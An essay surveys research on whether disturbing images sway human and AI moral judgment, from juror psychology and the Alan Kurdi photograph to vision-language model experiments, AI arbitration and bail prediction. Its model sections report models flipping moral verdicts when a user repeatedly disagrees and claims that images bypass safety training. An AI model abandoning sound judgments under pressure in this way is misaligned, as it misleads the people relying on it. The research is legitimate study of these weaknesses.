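A picture that changes a juror's vote may have misled the juror or helped them understand how bad the crime was. Justice Souter allowed for the second possibility in *Old Chief* when he defended evidence that shows the human significance of a fact. Philosophers and psychologists have debated the same issue, often with examples from outside the courtroom.

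### Picturing the person who is harmed

In *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012), the psychologists Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene tested whether mental pictures affect moral judgment, using dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In the best known, the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander into its path. A utilitarian would push, because five lives outweigh one, while a deontologist would refuse, because some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome.

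In the first experiment, 51 people took two matched memory tests, one with colored shapes and one with verbal descriptions of shapes. Those who did relatively better with the shapes were less willing to accept the killing (a correlation of −0.37). In the second, 43 people judged dilemmas that the researchers interrupted with a memory task or a short wait. Keeping track of shapes, which presumably made it harder to picture the scene, made people more willing to accept the killing. Keeping track of the names of shapes made no difference.

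In the third experiment, 370 people online read either the footbridge dilemma or a version in which the one death is a side effect of saving the five. They rated what they had pictured on a seven-point scale, where low numbers meant they had pictured the one person more vividly than the five. The average was 2.8 for the footbridge dilemma and 3.8, close to the midpoint, for the other version. People who pictured the one person more vividly were slightly less willing to accept the killing. In WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012), Greene suggested that people hear a description, picture the event and then "respond emotionally to that picture."

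This is only indirect evidence about photographs, because nobody in these experiments saw one. The first two samples were also small. Amit and Greene describe the influence of imagery as philosophically partisan, but their experiments cannot show whether the mental picture helps or misleads. A utilitarian can object that it leaves out five deaths, and a deontologist can reply that it draws attention to the killing itself, which is what makes pushing wrong.

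They also note that someone who watches one person punch another can see that the act is forceful and probably deliberate, but not whether the attacker wants revenge or is trying to subdue a violent criminal. The same limit applies to photographs.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On September 2, 2015, Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee, drowned off the Turkish coast with his mother and brother. More than 20 million people saw a photograph of his body on social media. By a conservative estimate, the war in Syria had already killed about 250,000 people, but the public had shown little sustained interest.

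The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month earlier. Average daily donations rose and fell as follows:

| Period | Kronor per day |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 |

Some of the effect lasted longer. The number of new monthly donors rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and nearly all of them were still giving in January.

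There was no comparison group, and the photograph set off weeks of news coverage, so the picture alone may not have caused the whole effect. But years of published death tolls had produced nothing similar.

Between 36,000 and 40,000 refugees a month sought asylum in Sweden throughout this period. Since the need changed far less than the donations, people must have been giving too much or too little at least some of the time, but the figures cannot show which. The surge may have been an emotional overreaction, or it may have been the most fitting response and the indifference before and after it the mistake.

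### Disgust from an unrelated source

If emotion simply pushes people toward harsher judgments, disgust should do so even when it is unrelated to the act they are judging. Psychologists call this incidental disgust and have tried to induce it with unpleasant smells and tastes, among other methods. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) reports a small average effect in a meta-analysis of 50 studies, some of them unpublished.

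The effect of disgust on moral judgment was 0.11 standard deviations before correction for publication bias and −0.01 after it. If 0.11 is right, a disgusted participant would judge an act more harshly than a random member of the comparison group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

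Researchers who give disgust a larger role can cite *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023), which combined data from 72,443 people and found that more easily disgusted people tend to make harsher moral judgments (a correlation of 0.23). But the four studies in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* suggest that disgust is not special. Sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral judgments. Easily disgusted people also gave more extreme ratings of things unrelated to morality, so they may simply react strongly to most things.

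According to *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), it is still unclear whether wrongdoing causes physical disgust or whether people just use the word for things they condemn. If people are just using the word, a mock juror who reports disgust after seeing a photograph may partly be reporting a moral judgment.

These findings are evidence against the idea that disgust makes people judge much more harshly whatever its source. Gruesome photographs could still have an effect, because a wound, unlike a bad smell, is part of the event the juror is judging. Whether that makes the juror's reaction a reasonable guide depends partly on what an emotion is.

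### Is an emotion a force or a judgment?

In a 1996 article, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguished two conceptions of emotion, which Kahan later restated for the Cultural Cognition Project. In the mechanistic conception, emotions are thoughtless surges that can make people lose self-control. In the evaluative conception, they are judgments about things a person cares about, and they can be reasonable or unreasonable.

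Kahan finds that Oklahoma judges assessed anger in two ways in their opinions about men who committed crimes after discovering adultery. In some passages they consider how strong the man's anger was, asking how badly the shock had unbalanced his mind. In others they consider whether his anger was justified, asking whether he was a "man of good character" or a "rounder and libertine" with no right to be outraged.

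Applied to a disturbing photograph, the mechanistic argument is:

1. Horror, disgust and anger are surges of feeling that contain no thoughts about the case.
2. A feeling that contains no thoughts cannot be a reason for or against a verdict.
3. Jurors should decide only for reasons.
4. So any influence of the feeling on the verdict is a distortion, and the judge should exclude the picture if words can convey the same facts.

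Bandes and Salerno find this view in many court opinions, including a 1957 Colorado opinion objecting that pictures cause jurors to "abandon their mental processes".

The first premise is the weakest. *Emotion in the Language of Judging* (Nussbaum, 1996) follows Aristotle in arguing that anger depends on beliefs about what happened, how serious it was and whether somebody did it deliberately. Suppose a juror is furious with a driver who hit a child, then learns that the driver had just had a stroke. The juror's anger will usually fade, which is hard to explain if anger contains no thoughts.

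The evaluative argument starts from this point:

1. Anger, horror and compassion involve beliefs about an event and its importance.
2. These beliefs can be right or wrong, so an emotion can fit the facts or fail to fit them.
3. Some legal and moral questions, such as how cruel an act was, ask for an evaluation.
4. On those questions a fitting emotion can be part of a good answer, and someone who feels nothing may have missed something.

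Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* describes Nussbaum's view that grief is the accurate judgment for someone who valued a person who has died. Bandes and Salerno cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's patients, who had lost much of their capacity for emotion through brain damage but kept their other mental abilities. These patients made harmful decisions or could not decide at all. This suggests that people need emotion to make decisions, but not that a jury needs to see any particular photograph.

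Under the evaluative theory, not every feeling is justified. Nussbaum borrows a test from Adam Smith, who imagined a judicious spectator who cares about everyone involved and vividly imagines their situations, but has no personal stake in the outcome. The spectator's emotions must also rest on a true view of the facts, or, as Nussbaum puts it, be "tethered to the evidence". In a criminal trial, the spectator would have to imagine both the defendant's situation and the victim's, but a photograph of a wound helps only with imagining the victim's.

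Disgust is especially hard to defend. In *Hiding from Humanity*, Nussbaum argues that disgust should never make a crime count as more or less serious, because it involves "magical ideas of contamination" and a wish to escape the facts of human life. A review of the essay collection *The Passions of Law* contrasts disgust with indignation, which people can explain to others as a response to unfair treatment. Kahan has defended disgust as a source of moral judgment. But if Nussbaum is right, the evaluative theory gives little support for using gruesome photographs, because disgust is the emotion they most reliably cause.

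Another difficulty is that someone has to decide which emotions are reasonable. In the Oklahoma cases, this allowed judges to reward men whose sexual morals they approved of. Kahan later lost confidence in the 1996 account and then began to doubt the view that replaced it.

### What words can hide

The best argument for showing a disturbing image is that an accurate description can leave people with too weak an idea of what happened. A Tennessee judge had this difficulty in a 1998 case, *State v. Collins* (unrelated to the South Carolina case of the same name about the dogs). A 19-year-old student was on trial for murder after giving birth in a bathroom, and the main issue was whether she had knowingly drowned the baby. The judge first said that photographs of the body would be admitted only if they clarified the medical testimony. After a recess, the judge admitted them, saying of the baby's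 recorded weight of seven pounds and six ounces, "I can't picture that in my mind."

The appeals court reversed because the photographs added nothing to the medical testimony on any contested issue. The judge did have a real problem, since jurors can hear the infant's size and weight in numbers without grasping what they mean. But a doll of the same size and weight would have solved it without showing them a bruised and bloody infant.

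Large numbers are even harder to grasp. In one experiment, people could donate to either one needy child or two, and saw each child's photograph, name and age. They felt less positive about giving when there were two children, and those weaker feelings predicted smaller donations. If sympathy can fade between one victim and two, we shouldn't expect it to grow in proportion to a death toll in the hundreds of thousands.

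One serious objection to treating a neutral description as the standard for a fair verdict is that readers may know every relevant fact and still respond too weakly. A picture that makes them harsher or more generous may then bring them closer to the right answer.

But the strength of a reaction also depends on what somebody happened to photograph. Alan Kurdi's five-year-old brother, Ghalib, died in the same accident and received far less attention. A murder victim who died slowly of poison may look peaceful, while one who died instantly and lay outdoors for weeks may look horrifying. In *United States v. McRae* (1979), the trial judge excluded a photograph of a child's bloody handprint on a wall in the family home. The photograph was very upsetting but had no bearing on the contested issues.

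Bandes and Salerno also point out that a photograph doesn't show the choices behind it, such as where the photographer stood and what they left out of the frame. Jurors know that witnesses choose their words, and cross-examination can expose those choices, but people tend to treat a photograph as the event itself.

Pictures may also numb people to suffering, when they are supposed to do the opposite. The critic Susan Sontag argued in an early essay that repeated images of atrocity deaden the conscience. More than thirty years later, she was no longer sure and asked what evidence there was for the claim. The fall in the Kurdi donations does not settle the question, since it could have happened because the picture left the news.

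### Matching the reaction to the question

Bandes and Salerno propose that courts ask what information the evidence is meant to convey, how emotion affects its communication, and whether that influence helps or hinders the purpose of the proceeding. Their approach suggests what is probably the most defensible criterion, which is to treat a strong reaction as insight to the extent that it helps answer the question being decided, and otherwise as bias.

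One way to apply this is to ask whether the reaction would have been different if the answer had been different. For a question of fact, this means applying Lempert's likelihood ratio to the reaction. If jurors would feel just as much horror were the defendant innocent, the ratio is 1 and their horror is not evidence of guilt. It also helps to ask whether the reaction would persist if something irrelevant changed, such as the size of the printed image.

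Suppose a law makes torture an element of the offense, and a photograph shows deep rope burns on the victim's wrists. Under the mechanistic theory, jurors should learn about the burns from a pathologist and try to feel as little as possible. The evaluative theory is better here, because horror at what the victim endured is part of understanding that it was cruel. The horror would probably be weaker if the ropes had left no mark and the victim had died at once. But if the same photograph also shows cuts that the pathologist made during the autopsy, horror at those cuts doesn't help jurors judge the killer's cruelty.

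Even the part of the reaction that is fitting does not help jurors decide who tied the ropes, and it may distort how they weigh the evidence on that point. A judge could therefore accept that horror is a reasonable response to one question and still exclude the picture because of its likely effect on how jurors decide another.

Suppose a photograph is relevant only to the killer's identity. It shows a bruise on the victim's back in the pattern of a boot sole, and the defendant owns boots with that pattern. The photograph may be powerful evidence, but the horror it causes doesn't help identify the killer, because the bruise would look just as bad if someone else had worn the boots. The mechanistic theory correctly implies that this reaction is bias. So does the evaluative theory, because anger at the defendant includes the belief that the defendant did it, which the jury has yet to decide.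 A close-up of the pattern would preserve all the relevant information.

Real cases are less clear-cut. In *United States v. Fields* (2007), a federal appeals court approved the use of 32 photographs of a murder victim as evidence. Some showed the decomposed body among brush and garbage, which helped explain why so little physical evidence linked the defendant to the crime. The court thought the images explained this better than "vague generalities" about old crime scenes. But it should have compared them with a precise statement of where the body lay, for how long, and what evidence the conditions would have destroyed, which jurors could have understood without being horrified.

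The photograph of Alan Kurdi was part of a public debate about several questions, including whether Syrian refugees deserved more help than they were getting. Grief was a reasonable response to that question because it reflected how much each death in the statistics mattered. A strict mechanistic theory would imply that people should have set aside the grief that finally led many of them to give.

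Another question was whether to use military force against the Syrian government, as 51 US State Department officials urged in June 2016. The answer depended on whether force would stop attacks on civilians and how likely it was to cause a conflict with Russia. Grief over a photograph of a drowned child could give people a reason to look for a way to protect Syrians, but the photograph was not evidence about either point.

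The criterion is less useful when people disagree about what the question is. Horror at pushing a man off a footbridge is a response to what the push would do to him, not to how many people would survive. A deontologist and a utilitarian can agree on this and still disagree about whether the horror is insight, because they disagree about whether what is done to the man or the number of survivors should decide the case.

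## How images move the moral and strategic choices of vision-language models

In Amit and Greene's experiments, people who vividly pictured the man on the footbridge were slightly less willing to push him. Images tend to have the opposite effect on vision-language models. When researchers presented moral dilemmas as pictures instead of text, some models approved of sacrificing people more often, and others gave much the same answer however many lives were at stake. In other experiments, pictures changed how often models cooperated in a game, or whether they called an act wrong.

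These experiments show that pictures can change a model's choices, though none of them used the gruesome photographs that courts argue about. Research on the models' internal workings has begun to explain how this happens.

### From picture to verdict

A VLM first runs the picture through an image encoder, a neural network that divides it into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. Encoders usually learn from large collections of web pictures with accompanying text, so the numbers capture what people tend to write about such pictures as well as their shapes and colors. An adapter then converts the lists into visual tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for text tokens, the words and pieces of words in the prompt.

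In many models, the visual and text tokens then go through a stack of layers together. Each layer updates every token using information from the tokens before it, weighted by a mechanism called attention. If the question comes after the picture, the question's tokens take in some information from the picture. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and these scores determine the probability of each possible answer.

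Suppose the only possible answers are "wrong" and "not wrong". The probability of "wrong" is then:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

Here m, the margin, is the score of "wrong" minus the score of "not wrong". In an invented example, a margin of 0.6 gives "wrong" a probability of 65 percent. If an irrelevant picture lowers the margin by 0.8, the probability falls to 45 percent, and a model that always gives its most probable answer changes its verdict. With an initial margin of 3, the same picture would lower the probability from 95 to 90 percent, and the verdict would stay the same.

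An irrelevant picture can interfere with a model's judgment at several points. The image encoder may misread the picture or carry over an association from the training data. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral judgments about pictures, notes that a model can reach a plausible verdict from visual details that aren't in the picture. The picture's content can also mix into the model's representation of the question's tokens.

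The mere presence of an image sometimes changes a model's choices. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found 15 settings in which a blank image clearly changed how readily a model refused requests, and in 11 of them text of the same length did not reproduce the change. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), attaching an image changed about 15 percent of the labels given by 13 VLM judges, but most of the changes were not toward what the image showed.

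### The same dilemma as text, caption and picture

The Moral Dilemma Simulation, the benchmark used in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, contains 84,240 versions of 23 dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat and a hiring decision. Software draws each version as a scene from a simple video game and writes the description of the dilemma into the picture.

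The researchers gave the dilemmas to six models in three formats. In text mode, the model received a short written description. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out the writing in it, then answered from that text alone. In image mode, it received only the picture. In all three modes, it had to answer yes or no.

The clearest test used 2,105 samples in which only the number of lives at stake mattered. In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B favored acting about 10 percent of the time when ten people would die for each one saved, and about 60 percent when ten would survive for each one killed. In image mode, the figure stayed between 30 and 35 percent regardless of the ratio. The model became nearly indifferent to how many people would live or die. A general shift toward caution or permissiveness would have moved the figure in the same direction at both extremes.

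LLaVA-v1.6-34B favored acting about 10 percent of the time in text mode and almost always in image mode. The researchers conclude that the picture bypassed the model's safety training entirely. But the model barely responded to the number of lives in text mode either, so the picture did not remove an existing sensitivity to it. If "yes" always means acting, a general tendency to say yes to questions inside pictures would also produce this shift toward acting.

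There were exceptions. Gemini-2.5-flash remained sensitive to the number of lives in every format, and Qwen3-VL-32B changed less than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

Another part of the study estimated how particular features of a dilemma changed the odds that a model would favor acting. One feature was whether someone's death was the means of saving the others, as on the footbridge, and another was whether the decision-maker would benefit. In this table, a number below 1 means that the feature made acting less likely, and a number above 1 means that it made acting more likely:

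| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, death as a means | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, death as a means | No clear effect | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, personal benefit | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.58 |

For LLaMA-3.2-90B, more than a third of the change (measured on the logarithmic scale) had already appeared in caption mode.

Nearly all the models' preferences for some groups over others also shrank toward zero in image mode. In text mode, the models favored humans over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals, but also women over men and the poor over the rich. The researchers treat the change as a failure, and for humans and animals it probably is. But a judge is supposed to be indifferent to whether a victim was rich, so losing some of these preferences does little harm.

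A further analysis seems to contradict this. In versions of the trolley problem, the researchers attributed 58 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's decision pattern to the characters' traits in caption mode and 95 percent in image mode, and they conclude that pictures amplify demographic bias. But these figures are shares of a total, and the share due to the number of lives fell from about 22 percent to under 5 percent, so the traits' share could have risen even if they had no more influence than before.

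### What the dilemma pictures can show

In image mode, the model had to find the text in the image, work out the dilemma and decide, all before writing anything. In caption mode, it had already written out what the image contained. The difference between the two modes may therefore come partly from the extra writing step rather than from seeing the scene.

The researchers checked that the models could read the text in the images, and LLaMA-3.2-90B transcribed it with 99 percent accuracy in the test that varied the number of lives. But copying text is easier than finding two numbers in it and weighing them while giving a one-word answer. Some models transcribed the trolley problems less accurately. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was only 67 percent, with refusals counted as failures.

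The study shows that these models decide differently when the entire case is a picture, which is a real concern for anyone who feeds scanned documents to a VLM. But a court or moderator would more often give a model a written case with a picture attached, and the study has no condition that keeps the dilemma as text and adds only the scene. It is therefore weaker evidence on whether a picture biases the reading of a written case.

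The researchers compare image mode to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and text mode to the slower, more deliberate System 2. They offer this as an analogy and a hypothesis, but it fits the results poorly. In the human studies they cite, quick emotional reactions make people reject using someone's death as a means to an end, whereas several models objected to this less in image mode than in text mode.

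They also suggest that developers do most of their safety training on text, which leaves images less well covered. This is more plausible, but their evidence is thin. Gemini-2.5-flash's refusal rate fell only from 1.06 percent in text mode to 0.51 percent in image mode in one set of dilemmas, and from 0.55 to 0.06 percent in another. The researchers had also turned off the model's adjustable safety filters. Changes in so few answers can't explain much about how the models decide.

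Three of the six models date from 2024, and all six are now well behind the strongest available. Newer models may be less affected, since both exceptions came out in 2025. But Qwen3-VL-8B also came out that year, and its answers became much less sensitive to the number of lives.

### Kind and selfish pictures in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026) uses a version in which each player loses $1 if both cooperate and $3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses $5. Defecting is therefore better for a player in any single round, whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

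Ong gave six models the rules in text along with an AI-generated picture of somebody being either kind and helpful or selfish and aggressive. There were 30 pictures of each kind, and each model played 200 opening rounds with each picture. The models chose their answers at random according to the probabilities, so the same picture could lead to different choices. On average, they defected this often:

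| Model | Kind pictures | Selfish pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 79.4% | 79.5% |

Every model except LLaMA-3.2-11B defected significantly more often after selfish pictures. Ong puts the typical effect at roughly 5 to 10 percentage points and notes that other factors may matter more in some uses.

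Pixtral-12B's defection rate depended more on whether it saw a picture than on whether the picture was kind or selfish. It defected in 37 percent of rounds without a picture and 63 percent after kind pictures, while the rates for kind and selfish pictures differed by only 10 points. If kind pictures had made the model kinder, the rate should have fallen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did defect less after kind pictures than with no picture (40 percent), and selfish pictures barely changed its rate.

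The pictures may also have been relevant to the choice. The prompt mentioned an opponent but didn't explain the picture's purpose, so a model could treat a picture of an aggressive person as a clue about the opponent. In a game with many rounds, a player who expects aggression has some reason to defect. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a simple association between pictures that suggest selfishness and selfish choices.

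In another test, Ong put the table of payoffs into a picture and colored mutual cooperation green and mutual defection red, or the reverse. The payoffs stayed the same, but Gemini 2.0 Flash defected in 38 percent of 1,000 rounds when cooperation was green and in 96 percent when defection was green. This was by far the largest effect in the study, and the pictures contained no people. GPT-4o and Pixtral-12B also defected more when defection was green, by 7 and 9 percentage points. Green often marks a recommended option in charts and on buttons, and the models may have learned that association.

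A model's choices can be affected by one kind of picture and not another. The pictures of people changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choices, but the colors had no significant effect. Neither affected LLaMA-3.2-11B, but in the Moral Dilemma Simulation, the 90-billion-parameter version was the one whose choices stopped depending on the number of lives. All six models Ong tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

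### Persuasive words and misleading icons

Words can move a model's moral verdict more than pictures do. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* tested 23 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families on real photographs with accompanying text. After each model had judged a case, the researchers made one of five changes that they considered morally irrelevant, and counted how often the verdict flipped. The ranges cover averages for personal, interpersonal and societal cases:

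| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| The answer has to begin with the opposite verdict | 62–64% |
| The user keeps disagreeing, up to five times | 58–60% |
| The prompt adds an invented justification | 41–45% |
| The image has the invented justification written on it | 23–27% |
| The image has a check mark or a cross on it | 12–13% |

The two versions of the invented justification make the most informative comparison, because they differ only in where the argument appears. The justification flipped nearly twice as many verdicts when it was placed in the prompt as when it was placed in the image. The researchers' main explanation is that VLMs give too much weight to language, even when it conflicts with the picture.

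Some models are also less susceptible to arguments written on an image because they can barely read them. Writing the justification on the image flipped only 3 to 5 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's verdicts, compared with 37 to 43 percent when the same argument was in the prompt. Better vision could therefore make a model easier to mislead with pictures, and in this study newer and larger models were not consistently more stable.

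The results don't show that a VLM would be unaffected by a disturbing photograph. The visual changes only added icons and captions to a picture the model already had, and none was meant to be emotive. A user who disagrees five times also has more chances to change the verdict than a single check mark does. Some of the invented justifications were claims that an act was legal or customary. The researchers say that such claims don't affect the underlying morality of the case, but some people would give them weight, so part of the effect of text may be a reasonable response to false information.

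Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions*, found a similar difference with science questions that needed no picture. Adding an unrelated picture, sometimes an emotional one, lowered the accuracy of 11 models by 0 to 5.9 percentage points. Adding a distracting text hint lowered it by 1.2 to 9.1 points, and every model lost more accuracy from the hints than from the pictures. However, some of the hints were false, while the pictures were only irrelevant.

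When researchers control more carefully for relevance, the advantage of text is less consistent. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a set of multiple-choice questions, each answerable from only one source, the picture or the text. They kept a question about a picture only if another AI model answered it correctly with the picture and failed with the text alone, and they applied the reverse test to questions about text. Two people checked a sample by hand and found that about 97 percent of the questions in it met this standard.

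The researchers then counted how often a correct answer became wrong when they added the irrelevant half. Pictures almost never spoiled answers to easy text questions, which the models got right at least 99 percent of the time. On separate exam-level reading questions, irrelevant pictures spoiled between 0.7 and 8.8 percent of correct answers, depending on the model. This share was reliably higher than the share of visual questions that irrelevant text spoiled for four of the seven open models, and lower for two.

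What seems to matter is how good the model is at the task to begin with. Across all 70 combinations of model, subject and format, a single line described the results well:

distraction rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy without the distraction

A model that gets 60 percent of such questions right would lose about 11 percent of its correct answers to irrelevant material, and one that gets 95 percent right would lose about 2 percent. Shrinking the pictures to make them less clear made a model more distractible by about the amount the line predicts, so the pattern also holds within a single model, not just between better and worse ones.

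### Why some answers flip

Zhou and colleagues also looked at which correct answers an irrelevant caption would turn wrong. Before adding the caption, they measured the margin between the correct option and the best wrong one. If one question is picked at random from those the caption turned wrong and another from those that stayed right, the first had the smaller margin 87 percent of the time, or 92 percent on the harder questions.

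The formula for answer probabilities predicts this, because a small influence changes the verdict only when the margin is small. Irrelevant material is therefore most likely to change the verdict in close cases, as gruesome photographs may do with mock jurors. This similarity does not suggest a shared psychology, because any system that compares two totals and picks the larger is easier to sway when they are nearly equal.

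To find the layer at which a model's answer forms, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the numbers at each layer into answer probabilities as if that layer were the last. With four options, the probability of the correct answer stayed near 25 percent through the early layers, then rose abruptly between 45 and 89 percent of the way through the layers, depending on the model. When the caption caused the model to answer incorrectly, the probability of the wrong answer rose instead.

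The change may be less abrupt than it looks, because the logit lens shows only when an answer becomes readable in the final layer's format, and the model may have computed much of it earlier in another format. The tracing also covered only irrelevant text added to questions about pictures, so it can't show how an irrelevant picture affects the answer to a written question.

Zhou and colleagues included two more recent commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, in one test. The better models were less distractible, but still affected. Irrelevant captions, which a person had written to tempt the reader toward a wrong option, turned 9.1 percent of Gemini's correct answers and 11.7 percent of Claude's into wrong ones, compared with an average of 27.4 percent for the seven open models.

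### How an irrelevant picture reaches the answer

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how irrelevant pictures affect models' accuracy. They took 9,052 questions that a model could answer from one picture, such as where a wineglass is, and added other pictures that did not contain the answer. The average accuracy of three open models fell by 3.7 percentage points with one extra picture and 13.3 points with five.

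Plain black images of the same size lowered performance by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so about three-quarters of the drop from five pictures came from what they showed and the rest from having more to process. For refusals, by contrast, a blank image was often enough to produce the effect, so researchers probably need both controls for each new task.

Extra pictures can lower a model's accuracy even when it can identify the right one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually could, but its accuracy still fell by 13.1 points with five extra pictures. When the prompt stated which picture was the right one, the model recovered only 2.3 of those points. Its accuracy returned to normal once the researchers removed the extra pictures.

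To find the route, Huynh and colleagues blocked particular connections inside the same model and reran questions that the extra pictures had spoiled:

| Blocked connection in layers 9 to 17 | Spoiled answers repaired | Good answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pictures to everything | 56% | 5% |
| Extra pictures to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| Each picture to what came before it | 10% | 57% |
| Extra pictures directly to the final answer position | 3% | 2% |

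The irrelevant pictures evidently harmed the model's answers mostly through the text. Their content entered the question's tokens in the middle layers, and the model then computed its answer from the altered tokens. This fits the attention figures, which show that more than 90 percent of the attention from the position that produces the answer went to text, and that adding five pictures hardly changed this.

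If the same thing happens in a moral judgment, an irrelevant photograph would change the model's internal representation of the question, not just shift the verdict slightly at the end. In the guardrail case, the tokens for "Did the company know the part was unsafe?" might already contain information from the photograph of the severed leg before the model weighs any evidence. This resembles the claim that disgust changes how jurors read unrelated testimony, but it is only a possibility so far. The experiment used ordinary extra pictures and questions about counting, size and position, and the researchers blocked connections in only one 7-billion-parameter model.

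### Disgust as a pattern in the model

A VLM that describes a photograph as disgusting must represent that fact somewhere. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for such representations in six open models. For each of seven emotions, including disgust, anger and fear, they ran 100 pairs of pictures through the model. One picture in each pair expressed the emotion and the other expressed contentment, which served as a calm baseline. They then averaged the difference in the model's internal numbers at a given layer:

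direction for disgust = average of (numbers for the disgusting picture − numbers for the contented picture)

Next, they added this direction to the model's internal numbers while it processed a different picture. If the direction represents disgust, the model should describe the new picture in terms of disgust. They used GPT-4o to compare the descriptions from before and after this change and judge whether the concept had appeared.

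Adding an emotion at the most effective layer worked 75 percent of the time on average, the highest rate for any type of concept in the study. The rate ranged from 56 to 90 percent depending on the model. Physical objects averaged 59 percent, and abstract ideas such as justice, danger and evil averaged 25 percent. The directions for emotions were most effective in the middle layers, and those for abstract ideas in later ones.

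These models have an internal signal for a picture's emotional tone, and it is easy to strengthen. But the experiment measured the models' descriptions of pictures, not their verdicts. A model with a strong disgust signal may describe a scene as revolting without changing its judgment of the defendant. The middle layers are also where irrelevant pictures began to affect how the model processed the question in Huynh and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has shown that the two findings involve the same process.

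The signal also does not show that the model feels anything. Deng and colleagues extracted disgust by the same basic method as "cat" and "cartoon", so the method also works for concepts that are not feelings. Tests of whether models can predict human feelings do not show that models have feelings either. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared VLMs' ratings of emotional pictures with people's ratings of the same pictures. A model could match the human ratings perfectly by learning which pictures upset people, without being upset itself.

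The method allows a causal test that the guardrail experiment could not provide. Researchers could turn up the disgust signal while a model judges a written case with no picture. If its verdicts became harsher, the signal would be a cause. They could also show the model the photograph and subtract the signal. If the model's verdict then returned to the one it gave with a neutral description, that would be good evidence that the signal produced the prejudicial shift.

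Subtracting a direction may not fully remove the signal, however. When Deng and colleagues subtracted the direction for an object, the model mostly stopped mentioning it, but the internal score for the object's name rose sharply. They think the model was compensating because the picture still contained evidence of the object. An experimenter would therefore have to check that subtraction had removed the disgust signal.

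## Vision-language models as judges of cases, people and answers

Businesses in the United States can already choose to have AI draft the decision in some disputes. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, offers a system called the AI Arbitrator. It opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association's *AI Arbitrator* page now also lists commercial cases.

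Both parties must agree to use the system. They submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarizes the claims, exhibits and law for them to check. It then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, the equivalent of a verdict. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft.

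The association's description of the process does not mention photographs, though construction disputes often involve pictures of cracked walls or unfinished work. If the AI replaced each picture with a written summary that both parties had approved, the summary would work much like a neutral description. If the pictures stayed in the file, they could prejudice the AI's analysis or draft, where the parties could not object. The human arbitrator might notice that the AI had misread a photograph, but would find it harder to notice a slight bias in a plausible draft.

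The system had not issued an award as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The American Arbitration Association advertises decisions that are 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper. It gave the same figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed them to early testing.

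The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority interpret facts or apply the law, or if it is used in a similar way in arbitration. Under the act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. That rule does not specify how much an AI-generated draft or summary may influence the person who signs the decision.

### Mugshots in bail cases

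Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, tested what might happen if a VLM received a defendant's photograph along with the case file. They took 3,316 Indian bail cases, translated from Hindi, and attached mugshots of unrelated Illinois prisoners. They asked four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for a yes-or-no answer on whether the defendant should get bail, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the real court's decision.

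They then tried to improve the models, first by adding the three most similar past cases to the prompt and then by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. The last column shows their most elaborate method, which combined fine-tuning with past cases and labels for the type of offense:

| Model | Accuracy at first | With similar past cases | Fine-tuned, with past cases and offense types |
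|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42.0% | 58.1% | 68.0% |
| Idefics3 | 46.8% | 57.0% | 72.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48.1% | 52.4% | 75.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.1% | 65.3% | 68.5% |

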